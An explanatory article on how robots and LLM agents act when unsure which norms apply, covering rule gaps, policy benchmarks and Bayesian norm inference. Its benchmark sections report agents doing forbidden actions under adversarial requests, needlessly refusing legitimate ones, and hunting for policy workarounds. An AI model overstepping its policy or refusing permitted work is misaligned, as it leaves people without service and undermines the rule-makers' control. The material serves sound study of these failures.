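# How agents act when they do not know all the norms that apply to them

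## Norms, and the ways an agent can be unsure of them

A norm is a rule or shared expectation that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. A speed limit is a norm, and so is the expectation that people keep quiet in a place of worship. An agent (a person, a robot, or a piece of software acting for someone) cannot deliberately follow a norm without some idea of what it requires, but agents often have to act without that knowledge. They may be new to the place, have misread a notice, or still be following a rule that the people in charge have withdrawn. Computer scientists study the problem mainly within the field of normative multi-agent systems, which concerns groups of interacting agents in which norms help to regulate behaviour. The field borrows heavily from law, philosophy and the social sciences.

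A robot on its first day in a public library shelves books and answers visitors' questions aloud. Nobody has told it that talking may be forbidden in the reading room but not at the checkout counter. The situation comes from *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, which describes a person entering a library for the first time. There is a "No talking" sign, yet some people are whispering and others are talking loudly. One newcomer might reasonably conclude that the library prohibits talking, while another, who watched a group chat at the checkout counter, might reasonably conclude that it permits talking.

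An agent can be familiar with libraries and still be unsure of their norms. When Sarathy and colleagues showed people recruited online a picture of a library and asked which actions were permitted there, virtually everyone accepted reading and 91% accepted walking, but only 42% accepted talking. For a boardroom, virtually everyone accepted talking. The 42% could mean that people disagree about a single norm or that they had different parts of the library in mind, and a robot given only the percentage could not tell which.

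### The basic concepts

Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the disciplines that use the word "norm" do not agree on a single definition. Some norms come from an authority, such as a legislature or a library's management. Others rest only on mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. For norms that guide action, the volume draws on the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, for whom a complete prescription specifies who it addresses, what action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A library norm that forbids everyone present from talking in the reading room specifies all four.

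Logicians define these statuses in terms of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation. An action is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, permissible if refraining from it is not obligatory, and optional if neither doing it nor refraining is obligatory. Every action is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, and the permissible actions are the obligatory and optional ones. *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms* (de Wit, Doder and Meyer, 2023) instead defines "permitted" as neither forbidden nor obligatory, which the encyclopedia calls optional. For a robot deciding whether it may speak, the useful sense is the wider one, in which permitted means not forbidden.

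The three-way division depends on the assumption that obligations never conflict, so that no action is both obligatory and forbidden. Real sets of rules sometimes contain such conflicts, and an agent subject to two conflicting rules has a kind of doubt that the traditional scheme does not cover.

A norm is violated when something it requires does not happen or something it excludes does. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, count this as a violation only in the context where the norm applies. Their example is a ban on passing through London while travelling. Someone who flies from Aberdeen to Paris with a change in London violates the ban, but someone who lives in London and stays at home does not, because they are not travelling.

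Norms can be violated, unlike physical barriers. Andrighetto and colleagues call norms soft constraints and compare a train that anyone can board without a ticket, at the risk of meeting an inspector, with a metro station whose gates stop people at the entrance. An engineer could build a similar barrier for the robot by cutting power to its loudspeaker whenever the robot enters the reading room. Barriers work much better for prohibitions than for obligations, because blocking an action is easier than forcing an autonomous agent to perform one. The engineer must also already know the norm to build a barrier that enforces it.

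A sanction is any response that marks behaviour as a violation. It may be formal, like a fine, or social, like a disapproving look or the loss of standing after failing to help a friend. For an agent that does not know the rules, each sanction is also evidence of a norm. An agent's norm set is all the norms in force for it at a given time and place. The robot's norm set changes when it rolls from the counter into the reading room, and may change again if the management revises the rules at a meeting.

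### Four assumptions that hide the problem

Many designers of rule-governed systems assume that agents will know the norms. Oren and Meneguzzi list four assumptions that designers make in various combinations: that the norms are fixed at design time, that agents who join learn the complete set at once, that the membership never changes, and that every agent is aware of the existing norms. If any one of these does not hold, they argue, agents need a way to identify the norms or they risk "unwittingly violating" them.

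If the norms can change, a robot that received a perfect copy of the library's rules on Monday may be wrong about them by Friday, and it cannot tell this from the copy.

Suppose instead that newcomers do not receive the complete set of norms on arrival, so the robot has to act for a while on a partial one. Oren and Meneguzzi give reasons why simply telling it everything may not work. Limited bandwidth can make a large set of norms hard to transmit. The newcomer and the established members may have no shared vocabulary (an "ontology") in which to state them. And some norms are implicit, so they aren't written down anywhere. This last obstacle is probably the hardest to overcome in a library, because staff can upload the written regulations in seconds but would struggle to list everything that would bother them.

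If people come and go, one briefing on opening day is no longer enough, because those who arrive later will have missed it. The robot also has fewer people to learn from, since the regulars it watched last week may have left and today's first-time visitors know no more about the norms than it does.

Awareness also matters because people's behaviour is fairly good evidence of the norms when everyone knows them. When some people don't, a man talking in the reading room may be doing so because talking is permitted or because he missed the sign. Anyone who judges the robot faces a similar difficulty. Andrighetto and colleagues list as an open problem how to check that an agent was unaware of a norm when nobody can inspect its knowledge base.

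Without these assumptions, a newcomer may still know something about the norms. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) models an agent that knows a finite list of possible norm sets, exactly one of which is in force. In some systems the agent will eventually identify the right set however it behaves, while in others it must choose its actions well to do so. The paper also proves that in some systems, including some with only two candidate sets, the agent can never find out. Designers therefore cannot assume that norm uncertainty will end, and some agents will have to act well under it indefinitely.

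### Five things an agent may not know

Norm uncertainty is an agent's doubt about which norms are in force, what they require or permit, or whether they apply now. The sentence "The robot is unsure whether it may talk" can describe at least five kinds of doubt.

| What the robot does not know | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a norm exists | The robot has seen no sign and does not know whether this library has any rule about talking. |
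| What the norm covers | The rule forbids talking, and the robot does not know whether whispering a shelf number counts. |
| Whether its conditions hold now | The rule applies in the reading room, and the robot, stopped in the doorway, cannot tell whether it is inside. |
| Whether it is still in force | The sign is old, and the robot does not know whether the library has dropped the rule. |
| Which norm prevails in a conflict | A visitor in the reading room asks a question, and one rule forbids talking there while another obliges staff to answer. |

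Doubt about coverage and doubt about conditions are easy to confuse, but legal theory has terms for the difference. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) explains that Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin distinguished a gap of knowledge, where ignorance of the facts prevents anyone from saying whether a case falls under a rule, from a gap of recognition, where the rule's own concepts are too vague to settle it. The article objects that the two are the same if vagueness is only a kind of ignorance, as Alchourrón and Bulygin believed. That may be philosophically right, but an engineer still has reason to keep them apart because their remedies differ. A better position sensor can show whether the robot has crossed the threshold, but deciding whether a whisper is talk requires someone entitled to interpret the rule.

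Doubt about conditions can also lead to doubt about the norm itself. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that learned norms by observation while moving from a library into a boardroom. The first always knew which room it was in, while the second was unsure near the threshold and so attributed some of what it observed there to both rooms. The first agent's final estimate of how far the library permits talking was between 0.27 and 0.64, a range that contains the human figure of 0.42. The second agent's was between 0.57 and 0.78, a narrower range that excludes the human figure and so makes a wrong estimate look more reliable.

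Removing a norm can change whether past conduct violated it. Lawyers distinguish annulment, which removes a norm as if nobody had ever enacted it, from abrogation, after which the norm continues to apply to earlier events. The robot's whispering last week still counts as a violation if the library abrogates its ban, but not if the library annuls it.

Andrighetto and colleagues set out, for designers of agents, three legal principles for resolving conflicts between norms: the more specific rule prevails over the more general one, the rule from the higher authority over the one from the lower, and the later rule over the earlier. These principles do not settle every case. In the reading room, the ban on talking is more specific about the place, but the duty to answer is more specific about the occasion, so the first principle does not decide between them. If the same manager issued both rules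 on the same day, authority and date do not decide either.

All five doubts affect whether the robot may speak now. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the library once made a rule against talking, 95% sure that such a rule would still be in force, 80% sure that it would cover a whisper, 50% sure that it is inside the reading room, and 90% sure that the ban would outrank the duty to answer. Whispering is forbidden under this rule only if all five hold. If each figure is conditional on those before it, the robot's degree of belief that whispering is forbidden is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.31. The robot is least sure of its location. If it confirms that it is inside the reading room, the figure doubles to about 0.62, and if it finds that it is still in the corridor, the figure drops to zero. Confirming that the rule is still in force would raise the figure only to about 0.32. An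 agent that stores only a single number for "talking forbidden" loses the information it needs to decide what to find out next.

### Ignorance, disobedience and moral doubt

An agent that does not know a norm can behave identically to one that knows the norm and breaks it. Oren and Meneguzzi point out that a rational agent may choose to violate a norm when it gains more from its plan than it loses by the violation. The library robot might talk in the reading room because it never learned the rule, or because its designers reward it for each question answered and do not penalize it for drawing frowns. Telling it the rule would correct its ignorance but not a badly chosen reward.

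Ignorance of a norm does not automatically excuse breaking it. People who know a rule know that others can hold them accountable for breaking it, but Andrighetto and colleagues observe that this does not mean only those people are accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes what an agent ought to do given the facts from what it ought to do given its beliefs or its evidence. Suppose a librarian mistakenly tells the robot that the ban has lapsed, and the robot then speaks in the reading room. The robot has broken the norm, but it has acted reasonably given its evidence, so a reviewer who records only the violation will fix the wrong component.

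The same entry discusses uncertainty about morality itself, which is deeper than norm uncertainty but can resemble it. A diner who wonders whether the interests of animals count morally is uncertain between moral views, while one who wonders whether the restaurant lets customers bring their own wine is uncertain about a norm, which the waiter can clear up. The library robot's doubts are mostly of the second kind, because they concern what a particular community requires, and somebody in that community usually knows or has the authority to decide. An agent could be certain which moral theory is true and still not know whether it may talk near the periodicals.

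### Two opposite errors

An agent with an inaccurate picture of its norm set can make two kinds of error. The first is unwitting violation, in which the agent does something forbidden because it does not believe that the norm applies. For example, the robot greets a reader aloud in the reading room. The second is needless restraint, in which the agent holds back from something permitted because it believes in a norm that does not exist or does not cover the case. For example, the robot stays silent at the checkout counter while a visitor repeats her question.

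An agent may hold back needlessly for several reasons. If it infers norms from behaviour, as Oren and Meneguzzi propose, it can mistake a habit for an obligation when it has watched only a few people. It can also mistake an action that takes a lot of resources for a prohibited one, because people avoid both. Needless restraint can do harm, as when the visitor at the counter doesn't get her answer, but some of these mistakes are harmless. If every route to a storeroom runs through forbidden corridors, an agent may wrongly believe the storeroom itself is forbidden, but it couldn't have gone there anyway without breaking the real rules.

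The two errors also differ in how easily anyone notices them. People hiss or complain when the robot speaks in the reading room, which gives it a chance to learn. They may not react when it stays silent at the counter, so a robot that never speaks there never discovers that it could have. Keeping quiet when in doubt avoids breaking rules only if the doubt is about prohibitions. If the library requires its staff to answer visitors, or to call out when the fire alarm sounds, a silent robot breaks the rules too.

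## Finding the norms in written rules that are incomplete

A newcomer can usually reduce its doubt about the norms most quickly by reading them. A library's management can load the visitor regulations and the staff handbook into its robot before it starts work. But the robot still has to use the text to decide about a particular action, and it can make a mistake at every step. Even if it makes none, the text may differ from what the staff and visitors actually require.

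### From a text to a condition on an action

Somebody first has to collect the texts that bind the agent. For a care robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) lists international ethics principles, technical standards, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and guidance from several British regulators. A library robot with a camera would need some of the same texts, since the library's own rules may not mention filming. If one of these texts is missing, the robot can obey every rule it has and still break the law. Tests of AI agents mostly skip this step. According to *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for retail agents, the policies in earlier benchmarks are typically short single documents in clean language, unlike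 the policies of real companies.

The agent then has to retrieve the rule that matters for the task and act on it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) on an internal policy that requires offering a service credit before any refund. In one scenario, three versions of the system each retrieved the policy in all 30 trials, but they recorded the required credit step in only 20, 14 and 20 of them. A better search tool would not have helped, because the agents had already found the policy every time.

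*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits the rules of τ-bench, a family of benchmarks in which LLM agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. One shop rule lets the agent use the tool for changing an order only once per order, but does not specify whether a failed attempt counts. Cao checked whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on an unstated assumption. Before looking at any agent's behaviour, Cao found 17 points where a competent agent could justify more than one action, 15 of them in the airline's rules.

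Exceptions are harder to find than scope, because they are often in another clause or arise from two clauses together. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. The policy doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade a passenger out of basic economy and then change the flight. Cao found that some agents tried this while others refused. The benchmark's maintainers later revised the two tasks that depend on this question, allowing the workaround in one and refusing it in the other, but they didn't change the clause.

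Finally, the agent or its designer has to turn the rule into a condition that the agent can check before acting. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with templates. "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes a check once someone selects the money-transfer tool, the field that holds the amount, and a limit of $500. This works when every term in the rule corresponds to something the software can read. To check "No talking in the reading room", the software would need a way to detect talking and a map of the room. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks the relevant facts can break a rule in good faith, for example by sending a document when it cannot see who the recipient is or what the document is for.

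An agent can also break a rule whose condition is clear. Shang and colleagues gave an LLM agent its policy and then sent it requests designed to produce violations. The agent carried out forbidden actions in 13–15% of those episodes, compared with over 98% without the policy, so having the policy prevented most violations. With the policy, the agent also rejected about 9% of legitimate requests.

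Checking one action at a time also misses the steps an agent leaves out, such as confirming a customer's identity. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore converted each policy into a map of the whole procedure and had a second program point the agent to its next step. The share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62, averaged over three kinds of customer service. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where the procedures are the most step-by-step.

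### Why no rulebook is complete

If nobody wrote a rule, an agent cannot find it by reading the existing rules more carefully. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) use the economics of contracts to offer one explanation of why written rules are incomplete. They treat the developer or user of an AI system as a principal who offers the system a contract, made up of an action and a reward for it. A complete contract would specify the right action and reward in every possible state of the world. They argue that nobody can write one because there are too many situations to list and people struggle to express what they value as a reward. Some terms also change meaning with context, such as "harmful" in a ban on harmful bias.

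Contracts between people are also incomplete, but people mostly cope because law, custom and shared expectations supply the missing terms. A library's contract with a human shelver does not mention what to do if a reader faints, yet nobody would excuse a shelver who carried on shelving. Stanczak and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to draw on the same outside sources.

The comparison explains well why adding pages to the handbook has diminishing returns, but it fits the agent's situation less well. A human shelver already knows most of the customs that fill the handbook's gaps and can ask a supervisor about the rest. Cao points out that LLM agents lack this institutional context and access to supervisors. They have learned a great deal about norms from their training text, but not necessarily the customs of this library. A new agent therefore lacks part of the outside structure that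 fills the gaps in human contracts, and it has to learn some of it from people's behaviour.

An incomplete reward is also a different problem from an incomplete text. An LLM rewarded for helpfulness in training may learn to write long answers because they score better, and a fuller handbook would not fix that. The agent also does not really agree to anything. Stanczak and colleagues count a model that fails to learn the desired behaviour as having rejected the contract, which is a loose use of "rejected". A human worker can refuse unclear terms or be sued for breaking them, and neither possibility constrains a robot.

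Incomplete rules don't always cause trouble. Cao found two ambiguous clauses in the shop's rules, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks, because the shop's software rejects further changes once an order has been modified. The airline's software leaves the agent to enforce many of the eligibility rules, and ambiguities in the airline's rules affected seven of 50 tasks. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the software. Still, designers who can't remove an ambiguity from a rule may be able to keep it from affecting tasks by having the software remove the choice that depends on it.

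### What designers can settle in advance

Engineers can find some gaps in the rules before switching the agent on. Calinescu and colleagues describe a five-stage process for this. The team specifies what the agent can sense and do, elicits the norms, checks the resulting rules, builds them into the agent, and verifies that the agent complies. If the team cannot fix a failure at any stage, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

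In elicitation, ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users work together to write rules. They start from a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy, and look for something observable that can stand in for it, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help. They then write a rule in a fixed form: when an event occurs, the agent responds in a certain way, unless some condition holds. One rule for a care robot requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person does not agree to the call, the rule instead forbids it for a set time.

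Software can translate rules in this form into logic and search them for faults, and it found two in a sample of only three rules. One rule bans the robot from calling emergency support without a fallen user's agreement, while another requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a fallen user refuses help and a fire then starts, the robot cannot obey both. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by shortening the ban to one minute. The other fault is worse because the ban stops the robot from calling for an unconscious user, who cannot agree to the call but most needs it. The researchers limit the ban to users who respond, so the robot needs a new ability to ask whether the user is okay and recognise an answer.

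The checking software can detect that second fault only if somebody has specified that emergency calls must remain possible. The repaired rule is also incomplete. If a conscious user refuses help, the rule bans the call for one minute but does not specify what the robot should do after that. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and they quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover "every conceivable set of circumstances".

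A robot's design can also make it break a good rule. In one example, engineers design the care robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification software produces a sequence of events in which the robot finds the user on the floor, keeps fetching ingredients for a meal, and calls for help after the four minutes have passed. The engineers then have to change the design rather than the rule.

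### The gap between the specified and the required policy

Some gaps survive until testers try the agent out. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, ask whether an agent can correct its understanding of a flawed policy from their feedback. They define a policy as a function that takes the state of the world and a proposed action and returns either "permit" or "deny". The specified policy, π_spec, is what the written rules given to the agent permit. The required policy, π_req, is what the people who rely on the agent actually require. The policy gap is the set of all pairs of a state σ and an action a on which the two disagree:

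Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Suppose the library's only rule about talking forbids it in the reading room. If a reader has fainted there, the rule forbids the robot to call out for help, but the staff would want it to, so that state and action belong to the gap. If a reader only asks for a shelf number and the staff want silence, the two policies agree.

Choi and colleagues use the definition to separate two kinds of failure. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rules, perhaps because it did not retrieve the right one. A robot that greets readers aloud in the reading room fails in this way. In an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rules but still does not meet the real requirement, as when the robot stays silent beside the reader who fainted. Practice at following the handbook would only make the robot repeat this second kind of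 failure more consistently.

The definition handles obligations poorly because a function that only permits or denies actions cannot mark one as required. The silent robot is at fault for doing nothing, yet it has performed no forbidden action under either policy.

To build a test, Choi and colleagues looked for τ-bench tasks that four leading LLMs consistently failed, and compared the written policy with the benchmark's answer key. They found four gaps and sorted them into three classes.

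| Class of gap | Written rule | What the answer key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope (airline) | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations for health or weather reasons. | The agent also accepts other reasons, such as a work conflict. |
| Under-specified exception (shop) | Customers can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. | A customer whose chair arrived broken can exchange it for an identical one. |
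| Under-specified exception (airline) | Passengers cannot change their destination. | A passenger can switch between two airports that serve New York. |
| Logical contradiction (airline) | An eligible passenger who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel can receive a certificate. | The passenger receives the certificate without changing or cancelling. |

In all four cases, the written rule is stricter than the requirement, so an agent that follows it restricts itself unnecessarily. The opposite gap, where the written rule permits something people would object to, is probably more dangerous, but the benchmark contains no example of it.

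The four gaps affect ten of the original tasks. For each of these "parent" tasks, Choi and colleagues wrote three "sister tasks" to test whether a correction carries over to new cases. In one parent task, the customer with the broken chair asks to return it and then changes his mind. The simplified sister task drops the change of mind. Another has a different customer with a cracked cycling helmet, and the most complex one combines the helmet with the return of a thermostat. Of the 30 sister tasks, 21 are for the airline and nine are for the shop.

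### Learning from corrections

PolicyBank is a memory that stores the agent's current interpretation of the rules. A second LLM, the Policy Agent, writes the first version from the policy document and the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling a booking that has insurance. It records when that use applies, what the agent must verify first, what makes a customer eligible, and what to do if the customer is or isn't eligible. A final field holds anything learned from experience that adds to the written rule.

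The agent can look up entries at any point in a conversation, which helps when a customer who starts by asking about baggage goes on to cancel a flight. Afterwards, the Policy Agent reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, which is a pass or fail and a sentence on what should have happened. It then adds an entry, revises one, or leaves the memory alone, and the policy document never changes.

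The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results on the airline's sister tasks. The first column of figures shows the success rate on a single attempt, and the second shows how often four attempts at the same task all succeed.

| What the agent had | One attempt | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PolicyBank with pass or fail only | 0.31 | 0.00 |
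| PolicyBank with explanations | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Clarifications written by people (the "human oracle") | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Choi and colleagues' main claim is that PolicyBank closes "up to 82%" of the gap to the human oracle. This matches the one-attempt results, where PolicyBank gained 0.73 over the written policy alone and the oracle gained 0.89 (0.73 / 0.89 = 0.82). The figure measures the share of the possible improvement in success rate on these 21 tasks, not the share of the policy's faults that the agent repaired. On the stricter measure, PolicyBank gained 0.48 out of a possible 0.87, or 55%. An airline would care about the stricter measure because customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

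Gains in the other settings were smaller but still large. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.30 to 0.72 on the airline tasks and from 0.47 to 0.78 on the shop tasks, where Gemini's rose from 0.31 to 0.83. The paper's description of earlier memory systems as achieving "near-zero success" fits only some of the results, since these starting points are well above zero and ReasoningBank reached 0.64 with Gemini in the shop.

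The agent had a lot of help. Each set of sister tasks came immediately after its parent task, and the developer's explanation could nearly state the missing rule, for instance that the agent should offer compensation whether or not the passenger wants to change the booking. The Policy Agent's instructions also contain worked examples that nearly reveal two of the four gaps, including advice to lean towards allowing an action when a customer has some kind of protection and gives a reasonable justification. These hints were not enough on their own, since pass-or-fail feedback produced only 0.31. The experiment mainly shows that an agent can store a correct explanation and apply it to similar cases. Choi and colleagues leave noisy or malicious feedback to future work.

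Even correct feedback once led the agent to make a new mistake. After a developer corrected it for refusing an insured passenger, it read the insurance rule more broadly and passed the related tasks, but then allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. At a real airline, it would have given out refunds by mistake until somebody noticed. A second correction led it to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

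### Whose requirement is it?

Choi and colleagues took the required policy from τ-bench's answer key rather than from an airline, in places where other researchers had already reported that the key contradicts the rules. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A cleaned version, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, removes these problems, which include answers that involve cancelling flights against the policy or issuing certificates without the required preconditions. On this view, much of what PolicyBank has to learn as the true requirement is an error in the answer key.

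Cao's audit is more mixed. For two of the tasks on delay certificates, Cao finds that the written rule has several defensible readings and that the answer key follows one of them. Cao judges the answer key for an insurance task wrong under any reading, and finds no genuine ambiguity in the shop's rule on identical exchanges. For the passenger who wants to switch New York airports, Cao agrees with Choi and colleagues that the rule has a gap. But Choi and colleagues think it lacks an exception for airports that serve the same city, while Cao thinks it doesn't settle whether an agent may cancel the booking and make a new one.

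*PolicyBank* is also not entirely consistent about the supposed requirement. One version of the insurance clarification covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", and another covers any reason the passenger gives.

This weakens the case that these four gaps resemble those in real organisations. It does not undermine the finding that an agent can learn from corrections, since the agent would have had to learn an arbitrary correction in the same way. When an agent and an answer key disagree, the agent, the rule or the key may be wrong, and allowing only one correct answer per task hides which. Cao recommends auditing the policy before writing the answers, and accepting more than one answer where the policy really leaves the question open.

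### Departing from the written rule

An agent has to interpret a rule when its text is unclear, because even refusing to act relies on a reading of it. A clear rule that seems to give the wrong result is a harder case. PolicyBank does not test whether an agent should depart from such a rule on its own judgement, because a developer tells the agent what the right result was.

The argument for departing from a rule's text is that rules have a purpose, and the text does not serve it in every case. Whoever banned talking in the reading room wanted readers to be able to concentrate, and would be appalled if the robot stayed silent while one of them lay unconscious. The care robot's original rule would have led to a similar disaster. Because no rulebook is complete, an agent that never departs from the text will eventually do something like this, and people would have little sympathy for a human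 employee who did the same.

However, the agent may be confident and still wrong about a rule's purpose. It went too far with the insurance rule even with a developer's help. Agents also differ in how they depart from written rules. In Cao's trials, GPT-5 most often looked for workarounds, while Kimi K2 Thinking was the most cautious. Within a single task, GPT-5 took both positions on whether the policy let it cancel a booking. Customers have an interest in persuading an agent that their case is an exception, and managers cannot correct a rule if the agent replaces it with its own without telling them.

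The objections are stronger for everyday rules, so agents should follow clear text by default. Designers can write foreseeable emergencies into the rules as exceptions, as Calinescu and colleagues did for the unconscious user. In an emergency nobody foresaw, an agent should depart from the text if waiting would do serious harm and the people who made the rule would almost certainly approve, and it should report what it did. The case of the reader who faints meets both conditions. If a passenger wants an insurance refund because their plans changed, neither condition is met, so the agent can apply the written rule and pass the request to staff.

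## Inferring unwritten norms from behaviour and sanctions

A robot can learn about a library's unwritten norms by watching people. Those who know a norm mostly follow it, and some of them object when others break it. But both behaviour and objections are uncertain evidence. A reader may be silent because she has nobody to talk to, and a man may frown because he has a headache rather than because someone broke a norm.

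Oren and Meneguzzi note that an agent can also learn norms by asking, or from sanctions on its own actions. The advantage of watching others over trial and error is that the agent learns from their mistakes instead of its own.

### Updating a belief from what visitors do

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about the reading room, that talking is forbidden there and that it is not, and starts with a degree of belief of 0.5 in the first. Suppose also that a visitor talks 5% of the time if the norm exists and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

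new odds = old odds × P(observation if forbidden) / P(observation if not forbidden)

| What the robot sees | Probability if talking is forbidden | Probability if it is not | Belief that talking is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Six visitors, all silent | 0.95⁶ = 0.74 | 0.60⁶ = 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A seventh visitor talks | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Somebody hushes the talker | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

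A visitor is eight times as likely to talk if there is no norm, so one talker undoes much of the evidence from six silent visitors. But somebody is 50 times as likely to hush the talker if there is a norm. Together, the talking and the hush multiply the odds of a norm by 6.25, about as much as four silent visitors would. A violation can therefore be good evidence for a norm if somebody reacts to it. If nobody hushes the talker, the robot's belief that there is a norm falls back to about 0.50.

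People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants judged a norm less likely after the violation, and more likely again once a bystander objected. Bayesian models in which both norms and personal desires influence behaviour matched these judgments closely, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98.

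The arithmetic is simple, but somebody must give the robot the 5% and the 40%, and a real library has far more than two possible norms. Researchers have dealt with these two difficulties in different ways.

### Comparing plans with their alternatives

An observer can get some idea of how agents would behave without a norm by working out what else they could have done. Oren and Meneguzzi's method does this with a catalogue of plans that the observer and the agents share. The catalogue breaks each task into subtasks, and those into single actions. Each candidate norm requires or forbids an agent to perform a certain subtask or enter a certain state while carrying out a certain task.

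The observer starts with a list of possible norms that includes every obligation and no prohibitions. For each sequence of actions the observer sees someone perform, a program identifies the plan and its goal, much as a parser identifies the grammatical structure of a sentence from its words. The observer then strikes out any obligation the person ignored while doing the task, and rules out prohibitions on anything the person did. Next, the observer generates every other plan with the same start and goal. Anything that appears in one of these but not in the observed plan is added to the list as a possible prohibition, unless the observer has already seen somebody do it in the same task.

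Suppose staff can push a trolley of returned books to the stacks either along the corridor or through the reading room. When the robot sees a librarian take the corridor, it records a possible obligation to use the corridor and a possible prohibition on crossing the reading room with a trolley. If another librarian pushes a trolley through the reading room the next day, the robot deletes both.

The basic method therefore involves no probabilities, and a single violation permanently removes a true norm from the candidates. Oren and Meneguzzi's second version counts the observations that fit each candidate norm and those that don't, and accepts the candidate if the ratio exceeds a threshold. It also discards any pair of norms that make the same thing both obligatory and forbidden.

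The evidence for the method is thin. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, where norms banned drivers from certain places or from turning left. A newcomer identified the norms when every driver complied, but it inferred many false obligations after seeing only a few journeys. Oren and Meneguzzi give no accuracy figures, and the trial used a simpler version of the method in which norms did not depend on the task.

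### Learning from compliance and violation together

In an earlier method, by Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues, the observer instead looks for sanctions and tries to identify what triggered them, so it learns little in a community where everyone follows the norms. Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren and Savarimuthu (2016) combine the two approaches in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*.

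They represent the world as a graph in which each node is a situation and each link is an action that leads from one to another. A norm can require or forbid an agent to reach a node at all, to reach it immediately after another node, or to reach it at any time after that other node. This gives six types of norm, and the hypothesis space contains every norm of these types that the graph allows.

These hypotheses can overlap. If only two routes lead to the stacks, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other. The observer therefore keeps separate odds for each candidate against the hypothesis that there are no norms, since it can't divide a total probability of 1 among overlapping candidates.

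Every observed path changes the odds in two ways. The first change depends on the plans available. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a person with a known goal complies at some rate c, choosing at random among the plans that obey the norm, and otherwise chooses at random among all plans:

P(path | norm) = c × (share of compliant plans containing the path) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans containing the path)

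With two routes for the trolley and a compliance rate of 99%, a trip along the corridor has a probability of 0.995 if the norm bans the reading room and 0.5 if there is no norm, so observing one nearly doubles the odds of the ban. Observing a trip through the reading room divides the odds by 100. If the corridor is the only route, the probability is 1 with or without the norm, so the trip doesn't change the odds. This removes one source of false norms in the older method, where an unavoidable action could look like an obligation.

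The other change comes from sanctions. Enforcement in the experiments was more reliable than in most libraries. Observers noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed, and each step had a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to any norm. At these rates, a sanction immediately after a supposed violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and the absence of one divides them by about 50.

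The main comparison used a random graph of 35 nodes. The Bayesian agent adopted roughly the 18 most likely norms and planned its behaviour accordingly. Precision is the percentage of the agent's plans that complied with the real norms, so low precision means unwitting violations. Recall is the percentage of all plans complying with the real norms that the agent allowed itself, so low recall means needless restraint. The table shows average precision and recall, in that order, after 20 observed paths.

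| Chance that an observed agent ignores the norms | Bayesian method | Sanctions only | Plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method did much better than the other two, but a third or more of its plans still broke a norm. When the observed agents nearly always complied, its precision barely changed between the first path and the twentieth (63% to 65%), while its recall rose from 43% to 96%. It mainly learned from these agents what it did not need to avoid. When the observed agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, its precision also improved, from 40% to 67%.

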